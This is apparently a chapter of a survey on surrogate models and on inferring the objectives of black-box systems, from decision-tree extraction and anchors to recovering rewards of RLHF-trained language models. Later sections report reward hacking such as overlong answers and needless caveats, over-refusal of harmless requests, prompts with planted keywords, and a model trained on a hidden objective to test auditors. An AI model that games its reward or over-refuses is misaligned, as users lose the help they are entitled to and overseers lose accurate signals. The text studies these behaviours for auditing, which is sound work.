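Flexible surrogates are also harder to read. A piecewise-linear surrogate can have several terms for one feature, each with its own threshold, as well as terms that combine features. Shrestha and colleagues say this kind of surrogate is about as interpretable as a linear model, but cite no evidence. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say a person can still trace a path through a neural tree, but when the splits are gradual, every path contributes to the output, so a single path explains only part of it.

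### Anchors

A linear surrogate doesn't show which cases it applies to. The loan applicant's postcode coefficient of 0.32, for example, doesn't apply to a neighbour with low income, but she can't tell that from the coefficient. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed if-then rules instead. Each rule, called an anchor, lists facts about a case that are enough to fix the system's output, almost regardless of the other features. A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same output as the original case, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions.

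The documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes the method, describes how to find a rule. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the precision reaches a chosen minimum, such as 95%. If several rules qualify, it returns the one with the largest coverage. For the applicant with I, L and P all equal to 1, the candidates include:

| Conditions for approval | Precision | Coverage |
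|---|---|---|
| High income | 50% | 50% |
| Postcode A | 50% | 50% |
| High income and postcode A | 100% | 25% |
| High income, postcode A and low debt | 100% | 12.5% |

The method returns "high income and postcode A", which is the lender's actual rule for approval. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people in a user study predicted a model's outputs on new inputs more precisely and with less effort when given anchors than when given linear explanations.

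An anchor gives conditions that are enough to produce a decision, but these may not show a rejected applicant how to reverse it. For someone with low income outside postcode A, "low income" and "outside postcode A" each guarantee rejection, and each covers half of all applicants. The search could return either one, and neither would show her that she has to change both her income and her postcode.

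Anchors also depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose an analyst has records only from group X, in which 80% of the high earners live in postcode A. With a minimum precision of 75%, the search would return "high income" as a sufficient condition for approval, and the explanation would omit the lender's use of postcode. Among group Y, the same rule has a precision of 20%.

The Alan Turing Institute lists some practical limits. The method has to divide numerical features into ranges, may find no rule if the minimum precision is too high, and needs many queries to check each candidate rule.

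### Local surrogates for language models

An investigator can apply LIME's approach to a language model by deleting parts of the prompt. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates which sentences in the supplied documents led a model to write a particular statement. It repeatedly deletes about half of the sentences at random and measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement from the rest. It then fits a sparse linear model that predicts this likelihood based on which sentences remain.

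An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sentences. ContextCite can work with as few as 32 runs on longer documents, because its penalty favours explanations in which only a few sentences matter. It needs more runs if a statement depends on many sentences.

Researchers check such a surrogate on fresh removals. They delete new combinations of sentences and compare the surrogate's predictions with what the language model does. Suppose two documents both contain an answer, and the model gives it whenever it sees at least one of them. Code the answer as 1 and its absence as 0, let A and B show which documents remain, and keep each document half of the time. The best linear surrogate is

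0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

The surrogate gives both documents credit, but it predicts 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. It reproduces two-thirds of the variation. More queries would not improve it, because a weighted sum can't represent the fact that the second copy adds nothing. The formula A + B − AB fits perfectly, but it needs the term AB for the pair.

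ProxySPEX, which Landon Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for such combinations. It trains a large set of small decision trees to predict the language model's outputs based on which parts of the prompt are kept, then extracts the most important combinations from the trees. The search relies on its developers' observation that when several parts matter in combination, smaller groups of the same parts usually matter too. They report that ProxySPEX reproduces the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. It needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, SPEX, which took tens of thousands. The result is harder to read than ContextCite's because it includes scores for groups of passages as well as for single ones.

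Both methods normally need the probability of the original response, whereas Rezaee and colleagues trained their surrogate on generated text alone. Deletion can also leave a prompt with broken arguments and pronouns that refer to nothing, so the remaining sentences may affect the model differently than they did in the complete prompt.

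## Simple models that imitate a whole system

An investigator who relies on local surrogates has to build a new one for every case. With a global surrogate, she can study one simple model and look for problems anywhere in the system. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose inputs, either real records or new ones that resemble them.
2. Record the system's output for each input.
3. Train a simple model to predict those outputs. Common choices are a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first match decides) and an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature.
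4. Measure fidelity on inputs left out of the training.

### What a fidelity figure can hide

For the loan model, the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error over all applicants is

0.5I + 0.1L + 0.2P

The surrogate model has an R² of 0.88, but its postcode effect of 0.2 is wrong for everyone. In the system it imitates, the effect is 0.4 for people with high incomes and 0 for people without them.

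The surrogate also gets some decisions wrong. With the lender's cut-off of 0.6, it approves people with high income and low debt who live outside postcode A, but the lender rejects them. These people make up an eighth of all applicants. Anyone reading the surrogate would think they could lose a loan by taking on debt, although debt never changes the lender's decisions.

A decision tree can imitate the decisions directly. The rule "approve everyone with high income", which has 75% fidelity, is a tree with one split. A tree that splits on income and then on postcode has 100% fidelity. Rejecting everyone also gives 75% fidelity, because the lender rejects three-quarters of applicants, so a fidelity figure means little until the investigator compares it with the fidelity of always giving the most common answer.

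The first split doesn't improve fidelity until the second is added, so a program that chose each split for its immediate gain in fidelity would never choose the first. Tree-building programs avoid this by using a measure such as Gini impurity, the chance that two random cases from the same branch get different outputs. Splitting on income lowers the average impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, because everyone in the low-income branch now gets the same decision.

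### Extracting a decision tree

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each new branch receives only some of the records. With query access, an investigator can make more. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, invents inputs that meet the conditions for reaching a branch, asks the neural network to classify them, and considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. It always works next on the branch with the highest value of

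reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch. After a first split on income, half of the loan applicants arrive at each branch. The low-income branch already has perfect fidelity, so its value is 0. The high-income branch has a fidelity of 0.5 and a value of 0.25, so TREPAN would split it next.

TREPAN can also use splits of the form "at least m of these n conditions", which makes trees shorter. For example, the single split "at least two of high income and postcode A" describes the lender's rule.

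Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 splits and compared it with the network and with a tree trained directly on the data by C4.5, a standard program of the time:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
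| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, probably partly because they learned from far more examples. On DNA promoters, however, the extracted tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven. It matched the true answers more often than it matched the network, so it was a good classifier but a less reliable description of the network.

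TREPAN draws each feature's values separately, so some of its invented inputs are unrealistic. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fitted a mixture of clusters to the data and drew new inputs from it, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard program, in all 12 additional comparisons, though several differences were small.

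They also extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low-risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who could have advised them on how to lower their risk. Consistent with this, patients in this subgroup with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that used the forest to choose patients for preventive care could therefore have withdrawn care from people who were low-risk only because of that care.

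None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features by a standard importance score, because the effect exists only in this subgroup. A tree can show such effects, which is an advantage over a ranking of features. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.24 out of 1, but the researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the data and the forest.

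Extracted trees can vary between runs. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest, on average 52% of the nodes in a pair of trees matched. With ten times as many samples per split, 67% matched. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because different trees can give identical outputs. For the loan model, a tree that splits on income first and one that splits on postcode first make the same decision for every applicant. But a reader who assumed that the first split showed the lender's main concern would draw a different conclusion from each tree.

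### Trees that imitate an agent

An agent is a system that acts over many steps, such as a game-playing program, and its policy is the function that chooses an action in each state. A tree trained to imitate this policy only on states the agent visited can fail badly, because one wrong move may lead to a state that isn't in the training data. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER addresses this by letting the tree act, recording what the agent would have done in each state the tree reached, and retraining the tree with these examples added to its data.

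Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this procedure, so that the tree learns most from states where a mistake is costly. Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state s by

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the agent acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a once and then acts as usual. The minimum is over all available actions. If the worst action would reduce the total by 5 points in one state and by 100 in another, VIPER gives the second state 20 times the weight.

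The weights are necessary because a policy can match nearly all of an agent's actions and still perform very badly. In the researchers' example, always moving left disagrees with the agent in very few states but earns no reward, while always moving right disagrees much more often and earns almost the maximum.

VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that got perfect scores on the video game Pong, on a simplified version of it, and on cart-pole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. For Pong, the tree received the positions of the ball and paddle instead of the pixels on the screen. Software could check the trees for errors, and it found a situation in which the tree for simplified Pong would lose. The researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

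A tree with hundreds of nodes is easy for software to check but hard for a person to follow. VIPER also needs the agent's estimates of future reward or the probabilities of its actions, which an outsider with query access may not have. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree will perform poorly if no tree of reasonable size approximates the agent well.

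### Comparing a system's scores with real outcomes

An auditor often has only a file of past scores and outcomes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed training two interpretable models on such a file. One, the mimic model, predicts the system's scores, and the other, the outcome model, predicts what happened to people afterwards. Both are additive models of the form

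h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each hᵢ is a curve for one feature and each hᵢⱼ covers a pair. Because both models have this form, the auditor can subtract one curve from the other to see where the system assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

The method worked on two systems whose features were known. It recovered the exact weights of a simple rule for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It also gave no weight to the eight features that Chicago police said they had left out of a score for predicting involvement in shootings.

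Tan and colleagues then applied it to the COMPAS data. The mimic model and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences and on ages 20 to 70. The mimic model assigned more risk to Black defendants and less to white defendants than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men. It rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, although the outcome model gave them some of the highest risks. This last difference is less certain because few defendants were that young.

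These differences are clues about COMPAS, but the one about race has several possible explanations. The mimic model imitated COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale. A random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 records hardly helped, so the data probably lacked information that COMPAS uses.

The researchers developed a test for whether a dataset is missing a feature that affects both the scores and the outcomes. If it is, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other systems they audited. This is evidence that the COMPAS file lacks at least one important feature, though it doesn't identify which.

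A missing feature can make a mimic model misleading. Suppose an auditor of the loan model has each applicant's income, debt and group but no postcode. The best mimic model would have an R² of 0.85 and score high earners in group X 0.24 higher than high earners in group Y. The lender would appear to use group, which it never sees. The researchers' test might not detect the missing feature either. If postcode doesn't predict repayment, leaving it out won't increase the outcome model's errors, so they won't be correlated with the mimic model's errors.

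Tan and colleagues deliberately give the mimic model protected attributes, and treat a flat curve for race as a sign that the system doesn't use race or show racial bias. If the file is complete, it's reasonable to conclude that the system doesn't use race, but a flat curve doesn't rule out racial bias. With postcode in the file, the loan model's curve for group would be flat despite the gap in approval rates, so an auditor also needs to compare those rates.

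### Faithful to the system, wrong about the world

A surrogate can match most of a system's outputs and still leave out whatever makes the system accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this by training linear surrogates to imitate neural networks. On data about medical insurance costs, he reports these results:

| Model | R² against real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
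| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92, but it predicted real costs less well than a linear model built without using the network.

The size of this shortfall is puzzling. If both linear models were the best possible fits and all three R² figures came from the same data, algebra implies that adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² to about 0.98. Such a large and easy improvement is implausible, so part of the shortfall probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. Whatever the cause, no linear surrogate can predict costs better than the best linear model, so even one with high fidelity loses any advantage the network gets from being nonlinear.

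Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% by income. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest 10%. The surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle districts but more accurate in the richest, where the network had no training data. In the poorest 10%, fidelity fell to 0.29. An analyst who knew only the fidelity figures could not have told where the network's predictions were reliable.

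### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who can't see inside a commercial language model often study an open one and hope the findings carry over. The open model is an informal surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the commercial one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

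They used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly a model favoured one answer:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the models' log-odds, and did the same for the effects of deleting sentences. A value of 1 would mean that one model's results predict the other's perfectly.

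Median agreement over all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. For pairs of one open and one closed model, which matter most to an outside auditor, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Agreement on the effects fell to 0.17 when single words were deleted instead of sentences.

Part of the gap has a simple cause. Two competent models will both favour "yes" when the true answer is yes, which raises their agreement on predictions even if their confidence varies in unrelated ways. The gap shrinks or reverses when the comparison covers only questions with the same true answer:

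| Questions compared | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The last two rows are harder to interpret because selecting questions that both models got right leaves less variation in their predictions to compare. Still, agreement on sentence effects is never much above 0.5 in the table. Random variation can't explain this, since repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.91 or more.

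Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention patterns, the weights that control how much a model draws on each earlier token. Average attention was very similar between open models (median agreement 0.90), but it predicted almost none of the variation in sentence effects (0.002). So two models with similar attention patterns may still base their answers on different sentences.

An open model is a better guide to another model's behaviour when the evidence in a prompt is concentrated in one place. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. Counting shared words was right 63% of the time on the first group. An auditor can separate the two groups using only the open model, so she can tell which of its explanations are more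 likely to apply to the other model.

These results cover questions with fixed answers. They exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose developers don't release the token probabilities needed for this check, so an auditor can't run it on those models either.

Developers with full access can build a surrogate that imitates a model's internals as well as its outputs. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described circuit tracing, which builds a "replacement model" by swapping some of a language model's components for units that people can interpret more easily. For an 18-layer test model, their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the replacement reaches the answer the same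 way the original does.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box with a surrogate. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation doesn't know whether it is wrong. An organisation with a perfect surrogate could use it and discard the black box. A surrogate also gives developers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

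She adds that explaining a complicated system doesn't remove the practical problems of using it. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A rule based on age and past crimes would lead to far fewer such mistakes, but a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell a rule anyone can apply by hand.

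One reply is that the black box may be more accurate. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, neural networks beat the C4.5 trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. But the tests used small datasets and early tree-building programs, and Rudin considers it unfair to judge interpretable models by old algorithms. The extracted trees also closed between about a quarter and four-fifths of the accuracy gap. This suggests a compromise that fits her advice, in which developers train a black box, extract a tree from it and use the tree. VIPER's trees, for example, matched the original agents' performance.

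Rudin's advice is also of limited use to outsiders such as journalists and regulators, who can't replace a company's system and may have no way to study it except through a surrogate. If they can query the system, they can at least check whether the surrogate agrees with it on a particular case, which partly answers the objection about the unknown 10%. But two models can agree on a case for different reasons, so the check doesn't establish which features the system used. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and for an auditor these names are more accurate than "explanations".

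In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends simple surrogates by comparing them to highly simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas, which are literally false but help people understand. Many surrogates can imitate the same system equally well, and he accepts that they may not use the same features as the system. He thinks a surrogate's value comes from helping particular people use the system and draw correct inferences about it, such as how to change a decision.

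This standard is reasonable, but it makes accuracy about features more important than Páez's account suggests. A low-income applicant outside postcode A who studied the one-split tree would conclude that a higher income would get her the loan. But she could raise her income and still be refused, because the system also uses postcode, which the tree leaves out.

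## Inferring the objective behind a system's behaviour

A surrogate that copies a system's actions is reliable only in situations like those in its training data. A decision tree that imitates a delivery robot's turns in one building is no help in predicting its turns in a building with a different floor plan. Someone who knew that the robot was heading for the nearest charging point could predict its route in both. An objective is also often much shorter to state than the behaviour it produces (McGill lecture notes, 2024). However, many objectives usually fit the same behaviour, and they may lead to different predictions in the new situations an investigator cares about.

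### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and describes every reward function that would make it optimal.

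If the reward depends only on which state the agent is in, the behaviour is optimal when no other action would lead somewhere better. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This must hold for every state s and action a. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s, and V(s′) is the total future reward from s′ if the agent keeps choosing actions according to π.

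Suppose a robot can be in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or switch. It always goes to B and stays there. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the total value of starting in each room is V(B) = 10R_B and V(A) = R_A + 9R_B, where R_A and R_B are the rewards for a step spent in each room. The robot's behaviour is optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A. So if we assume the robot acts optimally, we can infer only that B is worth at least as much as A. Even a reward of zero in both rooms fits the behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

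Maximum-margin methods add a rule for picking one reward function from the many that fit. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of each state and look for the weights that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the most. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, describe a version for language models:

1. Add up each feature over the observed agent's runs, counting later steps for less, and average the totals.
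2. Find the weights, limited in overall size, under which the observed agent beats every alternative policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and add it to the alternatives.
4. Repeat until the new policy scores almost as well as the observed agent.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own reward function. The paper adds that the algorithm may never recover that reward function. The method is therefore good enough for building a robot that drives like the expert, but not for an auditor who wants to know the expert's objective.

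Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. It needs a formula for how likely the behaviour is under each candidate. For choices between two outputs, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

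R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards, and α controls how consistently the system picks the better output. With α = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Unlike Ng and Russell's condition, the formula allows for occasional mistakes. It uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probability. Doubling every reward and halving α doesn't change it either.

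### Different objectives, same choices

In a hypothetical example, a system chooses between pairs of loan applicants. Its reward for an applicant is a weighted sum of I (high income) and P (lives in postcode A), and an auditor wants to know the weights. In every recorded pair, one applicant has high income and lives in postcode A, while neither is true of the other. For α = 1, the table gives the probability that the system chooses the applicant from postcode A.

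| Weights on income and postcode | Recorded pairs | New pair with equal incomes and different postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 88% |

The recorded pairs fit all three sets of weights equally well, a problem called non-identifiability, and a million more like them would not help. The auditor can distinguish between the sets using pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If she starts out thinking the three sets equally likely and the system picks the applicant from postcode A, their probabilities become 24%, 35% and 42%. After ten such choices in a row, they are 0.3%, 13% and 86%. But she can only use such pairs if she has query access to the system or happens to find them in the records.

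A maximum-margin method would return equal weights from the recorded pairs alone, because they give the widest margin under the usual limit on the sum of squared weights. Equal weights fit the evidence no better than the other two sets, but the method's single answer doesn't show this. A Bayesian method would show that the weights probably sum to about 2 and that the split between them is unknown.

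Some ambiguity remains whatever the auditor observes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions stay indistinguishable even with unlimited data, whether the data are expert demonstrations or comparisons between sequences of actions. For example, a robot might earn three points for entering the kitchen and lose three for leaving it. If every task starts and ends outside the kitchen, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the points cancel on every route, so an observer could never tell this robot from one without the kitchen rule.

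Skalse and colleagues also analysed how much the leftover ambiguity matters for different uses of the reward. Someone who only wants to predict routes can ignore the kitchen rule, since it never changes a route. The split between income and postcode matters because the candidate reward functions give different results for applicants the system hasn't yet seen. An auditor therefore needs the remaining candidates to give the same results for the cases she cares about, but she doesn't need to narrow them down to one.

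A system may pursue its objective badly, so an observer has to infer its goals and its mistakes together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Suppose a system always picks the applicant from postcode A. It might favour postcode A and choose the option it ranks highest, dislike postcode A and reliably choose the option it ranks lowest, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule. These explanations predict the same choice in every situation, so no experiment can distinguish them.

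An investigator can't identify a system's objective just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. A system that has the opposite objective and always fails to achieve it is hardly more complicated to describe than one that succeeds, since the descriptions differ only by two minus signs. A fixed rule can also describe the behaviour without any objective. The investigator therefore has to assume how competent the system is, because she can't infer this from its behaviour. The assumption doesn't affect predictions about the system as it stands, but it does affect predictions about what the system would do after further training had removed its mistakes.

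### Recovering a known reward from a language model

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model produces responses that score well but aren't good, such as very long ones. Investigators might catch this if they could infer the reward from the responses. To test whether they can, researchers train a language model on a known reward and then try to recover it.

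Joselowitz and colleagues inferred the objectives of language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The fitted reward classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Their abstract gives "up to 85%", which is lower than the larger model's figure.

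Neither figure measures how closely the recovered reward matches the original. Both recovered rewards sorted sentences slightly better than the classifier that served as the real reward, so they can't be exact copies of it. The method also learned from 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences, and an ordinary classifier trained on them might do as well without revealing anything about the language model.

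A better test is to train a new model on the recovered reward and check whether it behaves like the original. The table shows how likely each model was to produce toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF on the real reward | After RLHF on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

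The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger model, training on the real reward had barely reduced toxicity, so matching that reduction was easy.

Joselowitz and colleagues kept a copy of the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the copies for the smaller model classified text about equally well but scored it differently, with some penalising toxic text heavily and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because it gives a range of plausible interpretations. Some of the differences may be harmless, since adding a constant to every score can turn a reward for good text into a penalty for bad text without changing any preference. But when the copies imply different preferences, an auditor can't tell which one describes the model.

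Bou and colleagues deal with this by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, again with a toxicity classifier as the real reward. For each prompt, they generated one continuation from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it, and assumed that the second had the higher reward. The average recovered reward was higher for the right continuation in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% with the 8-billion-parameter model. On a helpfulness task, both figures were about 73%. Guessing would give 50%, so the method does better than chance but still gets about a quarter of pairs wrong.

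The data were split into five rounds, and the distribution was updated after each. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the real reward. Retraining is therefore a useful check on an inferred reward, which can score existing text tolerably well and still give its highest scores to text nobody would want.

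The evidence that the later rounds removed ambiguity is weaker. The measure of ambiguity is the logarithm of the product of the weights' variances, which was −196 after training in a single round and −897 after five. But the 1-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights to estimate, so the variance of a typical weight fell by only about 29%.

The method also treats the weights as independent when it approximates their distribution, which can hide non-identifiability. In the example with income and postcode, more pairs like those already recorded fix the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them. An approximation with independent weights can't represent that one weight is high if the other is low. It would give a narrow range for each weight, and a narrower one after every round, although the auditor had learned nothing about the split.

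The distribution is more useful for flagging suspicious inputs. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tested which signal best separated the resulting texts from clean ones. Uncertainty about the reward ranked a text from a planted prompt above a clean one 86–88% of the time. The average reward did so 63–71% of the time, and a toxicity classifier applied to the text did little better than chance. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data, but this partly results from how the uncertainty is calculated, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows with the size of its values.

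### Rewards a person can read

A recovered reward is of little use to an auditor if it is another black box. Joselowitz and colleagues justify their weighted sum by saying that each feature has a clear meaning, but the features in their experiments are values from inside the language model, which usually have no clear meaning. Two projects from 2026 try to produce a more readable result.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds, then

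P_after(response) = P_before(response) × e^(R/β) / Z

where R is the reward for the response, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R = β log(P_after / P_before) + constant

If training makes one response three times as likely and another half as likely, the first response's reward must have been higher by β log 6, or about 1.8β. Beigi and colleagues estimate the reward R from samples alone. They mix one response from the trained model with four from the original and train a network to identify the trained model's response. The network's scores then serve as the estimate of R.

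The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and real rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction reports at least 0.89 for all five. The recovered and real rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84–88% of cases. A model trained on the recovered reward scored an average of 4.41 on the real reward, compared with 4.55 for the model under study and 2.15 for the starting model, so it achieved 94% of the studied model's gain. A method that copies the preferences directly, without estimating a reward, scored slightly higher at 4.52, so the reason to recover the reward is to be able to inspect it.

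To inspect the reward, Beigi and colleagues split it into many features, only a few of which are active on any response. They looked for features that contributed unusually strongly on examples of reward hacking, then had GPT-4o describe what each one responds to. For a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats. Penalising such features in an overcautious model reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. But the search requires 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so an auditor has to know roughly what to look for.

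The formula assigns a reward to any change between two models, including accidental side effects of training. So the recovered reward is a compact description of how the model changed, but an auditor needs other evidence before concluding that the model pursues it.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe rewards in plain language. Their method, Obj-Disco, requires the reward scores and copies of the model saved during training, so it suits developers more than outsiders. It builds a list of objectives one at a time:

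1. Find the prompts on which the current list explains the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives such as "increase response length".
3. Have a language model score responses on each proposal, and select the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep it if several other models score it similarly and the scores follow a steady trend over training.

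Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of reward behaviour in tests with models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The figure is the average real reward of a model trained on the discovered objectives, divided by that of the original trained model. The calculation doesn't subtract the reward the model received before training. If the model already received 80% of the final reward before training, a score of 90% would mean that the discovered objectives reproduced only half of the improvement.

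Obj-Disco found that a public reward model for helpfulness encouraged "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", as well as clearer advice and longer answers. It found some undesirable objective in 59% of 34 trials, compared with 44% for a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance and 0% for asking a language model to list objectives in one go. Obj-Disco can evidently find problems that nobody specified, but a single run would miss them about two times in five.

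Tests with people gave more modest results. Participants saw sample responses and chose which of four objectives the responses illustrated. They were right 40% of the time with Obj-Disco's samples and 26% with random ones. In another test, they chose which of four models behaved most like the original trained model. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 36% of the time, the one trained on the list of objectives produced in one go 27%, and the untrained model 21%.

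### From small experiments to deployed models

In all these experiments the researchers had advantages that an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot would lack. Joselowitz and Bou and their colleagues took features from inside the model. They, like Beigi and colleagues, also compared the model with an earlier version, which companies rarely release. Most of the tests also used a single known reward for something the researchers were already looking for. If the prompts tend to elicit toxic text and the paired responses differ mainly in toxicity, almost any method will lead researchers to conclude that the model avoids toxicity. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder test by training a model with an objective that they hid from the investigators.

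The results show that when a single reward has shaped a model's behaviour, researchers can reconstruct much of that reward from the model's outputs. Large deployed models have usually gone through several stages of training with different rewards, so it is less clear that one reward function would describe their behaviour.

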